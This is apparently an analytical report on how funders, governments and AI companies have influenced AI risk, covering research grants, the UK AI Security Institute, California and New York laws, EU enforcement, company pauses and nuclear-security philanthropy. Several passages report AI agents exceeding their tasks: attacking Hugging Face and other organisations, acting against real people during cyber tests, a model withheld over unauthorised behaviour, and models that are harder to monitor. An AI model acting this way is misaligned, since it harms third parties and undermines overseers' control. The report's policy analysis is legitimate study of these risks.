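Funders who want more work on AI risk often need researchers to leave another subject. The economist Kyle Myers (2019) estimated what this costs in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

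Myers then looked at which scientists chose to compete for the money and how far each would have to move from their earlier work. From this he estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in grants to accept a 30 per cent change in research direction. In an earlier version of the paper, a modest change required an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The money also pays for research, so it is not simply an inducement to change direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concludes that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

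Getting researchers to change topic probably costs less in AI. A medical scientist may have spent decades building a specialised laboratory, while a machine learning researcher can often apply the same skills and software to a safety problem. People early in their careers also have less to give up. BlueDot Impact's career-change grants average $59,000, so $4 million would fund about 68 of them. None of the recipients would bring an established research group, so the comparison doesn't show that the grants are 68 times as effective. The fading effect also matters less to a funder who expects the most dangerous period within five years than to one planning for 2050.

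Grants to universities can reach only part of the field. Companies now produce more than 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a university laboratory would have to multiply its computing power by about 36 in three years to keep pace with the leading developers. The 90 per cent figure does not measure companies' share of research, and much useful safety work needs only small models or none. But for work that requires the largest models, a company head can reassign staff and computers without outbidding an existing grant.

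Outside researchers also have less information about AI systems. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters in their models. A foundation can pay a university researcher to study the risks of these systems, but it can't make developers release this information.

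## Cases of government and company action, 2023–2026

Decisions such as a legislature forcing developers to open their systems to outsiders, or a company head agreeing to do so, are too few and too varied for statistical analysis, so researchers study them one at a time. The usual method is *process tracing*, which means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for evidence that should exist if it, or a rival explanation, were true. Suppose the claim is that a governor vetoed a bill because companies lobbied him, and the rival explanation is that he would have vetoed it anyway. If his diary shows that he made up his mind before any company contacted him, the claim is false, but if he decided afterwards, either explanation could still be true. A veto message that repeats a paragraph from a company's letter would be far stronger evidence for the claim, because it is hard to explain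 otherwise. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called tests like the diary check, which a true claim must pass, hoop tests, and evidence like the copied paragraph a smoking gun.

The strength of a trace as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. If the two seem equally likely at first, and a trace has an 80 per cent chance of appearing under the claim and a 20 per cent chance under the rival, finding it should raise the claim's probability from 50 to 80 per cent. If the trace had a 60 per cent chance of appearing under the rival, the probability would rise only to 57 per cent. Ministers and chief executives usually have a reason to make their own decisions look good, so dates and successive drafts are often better evidence than their accounts.

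### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in 2023. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and in November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. At his summit at Bletchley Park the same week, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. The Labour government that followed kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

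Without Sunak's decision, government testing of AI models would probably have come later and on a smaller scale. Some government would probably still have started it, since the United States announced its own institute in the same week. But the American institute has about an eighth of the British one's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

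AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and tells the developers what it finds, but it can't approve or ban a model, so any effect on safety depends on what the developers do next. The British government often cites the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, which rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The improvement is weak evidence of AISI's influence, because developers employ their own testers and would have strengthened their safeguards to some degree anyway.

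In September 2025, OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed accounts of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said it responded with engineering fixes, stricter policy enforcement and further training of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. This is better evidence of AISI's effect than the 40-fold figure, because OpenAI's account links AISI's findings to specific fixes. OpenAI had other outside testers, who might have found some of the same weaknesses later, and it had a reason to advertise its cooperation. Even so, AISI probably made some of these safeguards stronger.

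Testing also carries risks. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work at the end of September, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

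AISI's access to unreleased models also proved fragile in September. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although American testers had the model. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays the report from Politico. But only weeks earlier AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was new or OpenAI had not followed it.

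By October AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited talks with the Americans but said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no law compelling developers to hand over a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but more than a year later LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill.

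AISI may have influenced ministers more than companies. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

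The letter may well have prompted Burnham to speak, but other events may have too. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack that he said had used AI tools had just forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that he also asked AISI to publish the letter, and a prime minister who had already decided to act would have wanted it made public. AISI probably influenced what Burnham said, but the cyberattack may have had more influence on when he said it.

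### State laws in California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047. The final version would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

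The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice (now Encode). The Action Fund's sister charity had received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

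Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed the criminal penalty for lying to the state about safety plans, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener acknowledged that many of the amendments came from Anthropic's suggestions, which is about the strongest evidence process tracing can provide that a company influenced the text. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

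Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, on 29 September. Twelve days earlier, he had publicly repeated one of the opponents' main arguments, that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source developers. This is consistent with lobbying having caused the veto, but doesn't prove it. His veto message supports that explanation less well. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones could be just as dangerous, but few of the companies fighting the bill wanted a law that covered more models. Newsom also had his own reasons to protect one of California's biggest industries, so he might have vetoed the bill even if OpenAI and Meta had not lobbied against it.

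Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the bill still led to a law. On the day of the veto, he announced a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. The experts published their report in June, and in July Wiener followed their recommendations by adding rules on published safety plans and incident reports. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Given this sequence of drafts, SB 53 would probably not have existed in this form without SB 1047. A donor who had funded the SB 1047 campaign and judged it on the day of the veto would have dismissed it too early.

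Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project supported SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that already followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. To get Newsom's signature, Wiener gave up the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

New York went through a similar process more quickly. State Assembly member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Technology trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it early in 2026, and the amended text closely follows California's SB 53.

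| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force from January 2026 | Replaced by amendment | In force from January 2027 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
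| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and nine tenths of the penalties. California's SB 53 may have both helped and hurt them. Hochul could sign a similar law without much risk that companies would single out New York, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result. But SB 53 also gave her a milder law to replace theirs with. President Trump's order against state AI laws, issued only days before she signed, may also have made her cautious.

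Most of the covered companies had already published safety plans before any law required it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies from around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised to do so. The main changes under SB 53 are that a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores or lies about its own plan, and that employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. The maximum penalty is $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that the full requirements cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

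Under SB 53, a company can also rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its plan less than two months after the law took effect and removed the plan's best-known promise.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American state law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

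The Act had some effect before its enforcement powers began. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission privately about their agents' attacks on other organisations before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act requires such reports, so it plausibly prompted these briefings. The public would probably have learned of the Hugging Face attack anyway, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself a week before OpenAI's announcement.

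The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than the title suggests. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may test a model itself.

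On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

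Another case supports Virkkunen's complaint about the press. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May. Google disclosed the attacks only after The Wall Street Journal, a newspaper with no legal powers, had asked about them.

It is not yet clear whether the Act covers the agents' attacks on other organisations, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts some research and development. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the testing of models outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only once a model is on the market, and the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before that point. The Commission could still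 ask about the security of a model already on sale, and it has done so.

By late November the Commission was still collecting answers. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders asking for every later step too, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The AI Office may have too few people for such checks, because only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

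Enforcement has so far produced information for regulators and legal work for companies. When OpenAI explained its pause in August, it cited the Hugging Face attack, not a European demand. The threat of a large fine may have made companies more careful in ways that left no evidence, but process tracing can't establish that the AI Office caused such changes.

### What companies did on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back work several times for reasons of safety.

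| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer 2022 | Its first Claude chatbot | Fear of starting a race | OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Possible use in making biological weapons | Almost a week of tests |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
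| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | Another incident with an agent | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Shelved its planned October release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Initial training of its next model | A "higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks |

The earliest case shows most clearly how competition can limit the effect of one company's restraint. In 2022, Amodei kept Claude for internal testing because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger systems, but the release of ChatGPT that November set one off anyway. If releasing Claude in August would have started the race, his restraint delayed it by about three months. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei himself was not sure it had been right.

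A year later, Anthropic tried to turn such restraint into a rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to stop training or releasing models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would then make it binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, and SB 53 made such documents compulsory in California.

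The policy had some effect on a real release. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was raising money at a valuation of more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to release new models, but he ordered more tests anyway. The model proved less dangerous than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It is unknown whether he would have accepted a six-month delay if the tests had gone badly.

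Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the unconditional promise to pause with a conditional one. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence that competition limits what one firm can do, because the condition is about competitors and has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The unconditional promise had lasted about 29 months, until Anthropic chose to drop it.

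The short length of most pauses is weaker evidence for the competition view. Competition would keep pauses short, but so would problems that engineers can fix quickly. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it had better safeguards, and it may have needed 11 days to build them. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against a strong version of the view, because the company gave up the planned release of a leading model a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

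Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is the best test, since no incident forced it. The company moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. It also put off the general release of some frontier models and is moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The staff moves make it less likely that Amodei was presenting an ordinary scheduling problem as caution. He can extend the delay in January if progress does not satisfy him, though smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

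Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

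In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic, acting on its own, now waits 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to develop the next one. For a much more capable model, he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. That is about four to six times as long, which roughly indicates how much further he would go if rivals had to do the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of competition because the two rules don't cover exactly the same models.

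Investors were less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only eleven days before it announced the pause, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company under pressure to satisfy Wall Street, yet its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, and investors could turn against a longer pause, but chief executives can no longer assume that a six-week pause will lower their company's share price.

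Companies also benefit from saying that competition leaves them no choice, because this excuses what they already want to do. Virkkunen accepts that some firms are under pressure to sell products they have not tested properly, but says a company should not put its own system on the market if it thinks the system is very dangerous (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The record suggests that company heads can withstand delays of weeks, and that few have tried to find out whether they could withstand longer ones.

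### Staff

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government help with tools for a slowdown. They had not got that help by December. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with him to police themselves. Amodei was still asking for binding rules on 30 November, and he would have had less reason to if the government had acted on the letter.

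The letter may have had more effect inside the companies, but the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's pause in August came soon after the letter, but the Hugging Face attack explains the pause just as well. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the letter's. But he had signed the letter, so the essay could reflect his own opinion as easily as pressure from his staff.

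Individual employees also got attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that the race to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Burnham faced questions about AI in the House of Commons on the same day, but the question it describes was about Anthropic's refusal to share a model with AISI, which newspapers had already covered. A clearer effect of the researchers' warnings was a letter from Darren Jones, a former minister, who responded to them by calling for an international treaty. By resigning, Coxon gave up his influence inside Anthropic, and a company that loses its most worried researchers may become less careful.

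Employees may do more through their ordinary work. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers had raised. If they had found nothing or kept quiet, the company would presumably have released the model in October. They needed managers who were willing to listen and evidence that the model went beyond its instructions. The summer's incidents had given those managers good reason to listen.

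Two earlier episodes suggest that collective pressure works when its target has something to lose by ignoring it. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. He vetoed it three weeks later and lost nothing by ignoring them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board could have lost the company, and Altman was back within five days. The signatories in July 2026 did not threaten to leave.

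The OpenAI episode also shows that staff power does not always reduce risk, since the employees used it to defeat the directors whose job was to oversee the chief executive. A threat to leave over safety would be harder to organise. In 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI wanted the chief executive back, and many had a financial interest in his return, whereas a demand for a long delay would divide employees and cost many of them money.

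### Binding authority and direct control

Company heads act much faster than governments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. California took about 20 months to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. Even with its new powers, the AI Office took 74 days between its first requests and its second round of questions. In that time, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, restarted 11 days later, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

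Laws apply to more companies than one company's decisions do. Amodei's six-week delay applies only to Anthropic, while the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. But the head of a company has authority over some things the law may not cover. If the lawyers who doubt the AI Office's powers over testing are right, only developers can stop a dangerous experiment before an agent escapes from it. Regulators also depend on developers for most of what they know, and Virkkunen's questions show how little they sometimes know.

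Anthropic ended its promise to pause by publishing a new document. Opponents of SB 53 would have to persuade California's legislature and governor, win in court, or get Congress to override state law to end it. A statute is therefore more durable than a company policy, though not permanent. Colorado has already weakened its AI act, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027. AISI's access is less secure than a statute or a company policy, because a developer or the White House can withdraw it without changing any document.

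Company decisions are easy to reverse, which also has advantages. If Anthropic's 14-day wait turns out to be useless, the company can drop it the next day. A legislature that writes the wrong threshold into law may be stuck with it for years, and fear of such mistakes is one reason governors prefer weaker bills. It therefore makes sense for companies to try a safety measure before legislators require it of everyone, as happened with published safety plans. No company is likely to test a delay of a year or two, so a government that wanted one would have to impose it without knowing how well it works.

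## Cases of philanthropic action, from nuclear security to AI

Most grants for work on AI risk are too recent to judge. But foundations paid for work on nuclear security in the 1980s, and historians have had time to examine what followed.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Its president, David Hamburg, and Jane Wales, an arms control expert he had hired, paid for research on nuclear policy and for regular meetings between American and Soviet scholars. Hamburg also introduced the scholars to politicians, as *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* describes. The politicians included Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. The MacArthur Foundation also supported the field, giving seven grants to the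 Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last for $5 million over five years.

By 1991 both foundations were funding joint work by Ashton Carter at Harvard, William Perry at Stanford and John Steinbruner at Brookings. As the Soviet Union fell apart, Carter's team studied what might happen to its roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons. The team warned that control over them could break down and recommended that the United States pay to secure them. Congress was hostile to aid at first but changed its mind within two weeks.

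| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A coup in Moscow fails, and Nunn returns from a visit there worried about the weapons |
| Late October | A Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asks a group of senators for help |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a bill that combines help with weapons and humanitarian aid |
| 19 November | Hamburg brings Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to brief Nunn and Lugar |
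| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn–Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |
| 26 December | The Soviet Union ceases to exist |

The law allowed the Pentagon to spend $500 million by most accounts, or $400 million by others. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all their nuclear weapons during the 1990s. By Lugar's own count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by the end of 2009, though the Soviet Union had already agreed by treaty to scrap some of its missiles.

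Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) credits Carter's study with leading to the law. As a funder, Carnegie has an interest in making this claim, but independent evidence supports part of it. Carter stayed after the first briefing to draft the bill with three Senate aides, which is nearly conclusive evidence that he influenced the text. Several senators who had opposed the earlier bill also changed sides, and Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had seen in the Senate.

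The failed bill contained many of the same provisions, but it is an imperfect control for the effect of the briefing because other things also changed in those two weeks. Nunn gained a Republican partner, and the two men concentrated on weapons because general aid to the Soviet Union was unpopular. Four Soviet visitors had also come to Washington to ask for help, and Lugar later gave such warnings much of the credit.

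In *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), the historian Benjamin Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. Nunn's staff were already working on a similar plan when they met Carter. But philanthropy may have contributed to Nunn's interest. He went to Moscow from a conference of the Aspen Institute, and Carnegie and MacArthur helped fund the institute's seminars for members of Congress.

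If the foundations mainly saved time, their impact depends on how much harm a delay would have done. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, so the next chance to pass the law would have come after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Soskis thinks that delay could have determined whether nuclear material was secure. But the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early critique, argues that the programme had achieved relatively little and was paying for things like housing for former Soviet officers. If the first money was slow to secure any weapons, passing the law a few months earlier mattered less. American aid may also have freed Russian money for other military purposes, which is a form of funging.

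MacArthur's last $5 million grant can't be credited with all $500 million of public money, a ratio of 100 to 1, because the law had other causes and the field had other grants. If the two foundations spent $50 million on the field over the decade, and their work made the law 20 percentage points more likely, they moved an expected $100 million, or $2 for each dollar they spent. Both the $50 million and the 20 percentage points are guesses, and Soskis did not establish what the foundations spent in total.

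The foundations may have done as much through the people they supported as through the study. Perry became defense secretary in 1994. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme, and Laura Holgate, from his Harvard team, joined the Pentagon to help run it. They might have reached similar jobs anyway, but they had already spent years on the problem when they started.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

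The MacArthur Foundation gave about $100 million for nuclear work between 2015 and 2020. It estimated that it supplied around 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for groups in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field.

In 2015, its board had set a goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating existing stockpiles within ten years. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw "no longer a line of sight" to this goal, despite significant evidence that its grantees had influenced nuclear policy in other ways. An outside evaluation had reached a similar conclusion about the strategy but had not assessed the wider nuclear field. If Carnegie had judged its programme by so ambitious a standard in 1986, it would have closed the programme five years before the Nunn–Lugar law.

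The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that the field would be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new funders such as Longview. MacArthur eased the loss with a final round of grants worth about $30 million over three years. But Russia invaded Ukraine in the year after the announcement, so many groups were looking for new donors just as the risk of nuclear war seemed to be rising.

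In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview and two other funders announced a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, the size of Toma's gap, though she had already counted some of Longview's money. The Carnegie Corporation of New York later announced that it and its partners would give between $300,000 and $800,000 to each of 20 organisations. The replacement money came four years after MacArthur's announcement, and an organisation that had already dismissed its experts could not easily hire them back.

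Coefficient Giving provides a larger share of the funding for reducing AI risk than MacArthur did for nuclear security. If Dustin Moskovitz changed his mind about funding this work, the damage could therefore be greater than when MacArthur left the nuclear field, unless the expected money from AI companies' staff arrives first. This is a reason for other donors to support organisations that Coefficient already funds, even though their gifts would partly replace Coefficient's money and so have less immediate value.

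### Early donors and the first AI companies

Philanthropy for AI risk began on a much smaller scale. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to speed up the development of AGI. He and his colleagues changed course around 2005 because they came to believe AGI could kill everyone. Their main early donor was Peter Thiel, a founder of the payments company PayPal, who gave more than $1 million over the years.

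In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff credit MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with many of the field's basic ideas. Researchers still use their terms, such as "corrigibility", which roughly means not resisting correction. Someone else would probably have raised the same worries as AI improved, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines with badly chosen goals. In that case the early donors made this work happen sooner, as Carnegie and MacArthur may have done in a much larger field.

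The donors also helped start the industry that MIRI feared. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding DeepMind, the first company whose stated aim was to build AGI. Thiel became its first investor, with about £1.4 million according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a year later Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google to control AGI.

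Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, but few investors in 2010 took AGI seriously, so Thiel's backing could have brought DeepMind forward by a year or more. It is harder to say whether this raised the risk. DeepMind's founders worried about AI safety from the start, and a different company reaching the same point later might have cared less. MIRI's annual reports could not have captured this effect, since it came from an introduction rather than anything the charity published.

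Musk's first large gift for AI safety was $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The institute used most of the first round, about $7 million, to fund 37 research teams, many of them at universities. The grants gave academics a respectable reason to work on the subject. But Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already drawn attention to it in 2014, and AI was advancing quickly, so some of these academics would have become interested without the money.

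In the same year, Musk joined a group of donors who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Much of the money never arrived, but Musk gave roughly $40 million, about four times as much as he had given the institute. He hoped that OpenAI would be a safer alternative to Google. If OpenAI mainly added another competitor to the race, his gift to it could easily have done more harm than his gift to the institute did good.

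### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

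Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the grant's main purpose was a partnership with OpenAI, more than the funding. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and careful thinking about policy. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about AI from the partnership and to make safety work more respectable among leading researchers.

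Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017).

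Critics of the grant argue that it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Moskovitz, whose money paid for it, replies that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money somewhat earlier or from other donors. He is all but certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and he hopes that it slowed AI slightly. On his account, the grant had little effect on the pace of AI but put someone on the board who could argue for safety.

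The critics have a good answer to part of this, because training a groundbreaking model involves luck and more money buys more attempts. Suppose that each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. OpenAI would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough with $100 million, and a 73 per cent chance with $130 million. The extra $30 million adds 10 percentage points if nobody else would have given it, and nothing if another donor would have replaced it in full. OpenAI did have other willing donors, so the true effect was probably closer to nothing than to the full amount, but there is no way to confirm this.

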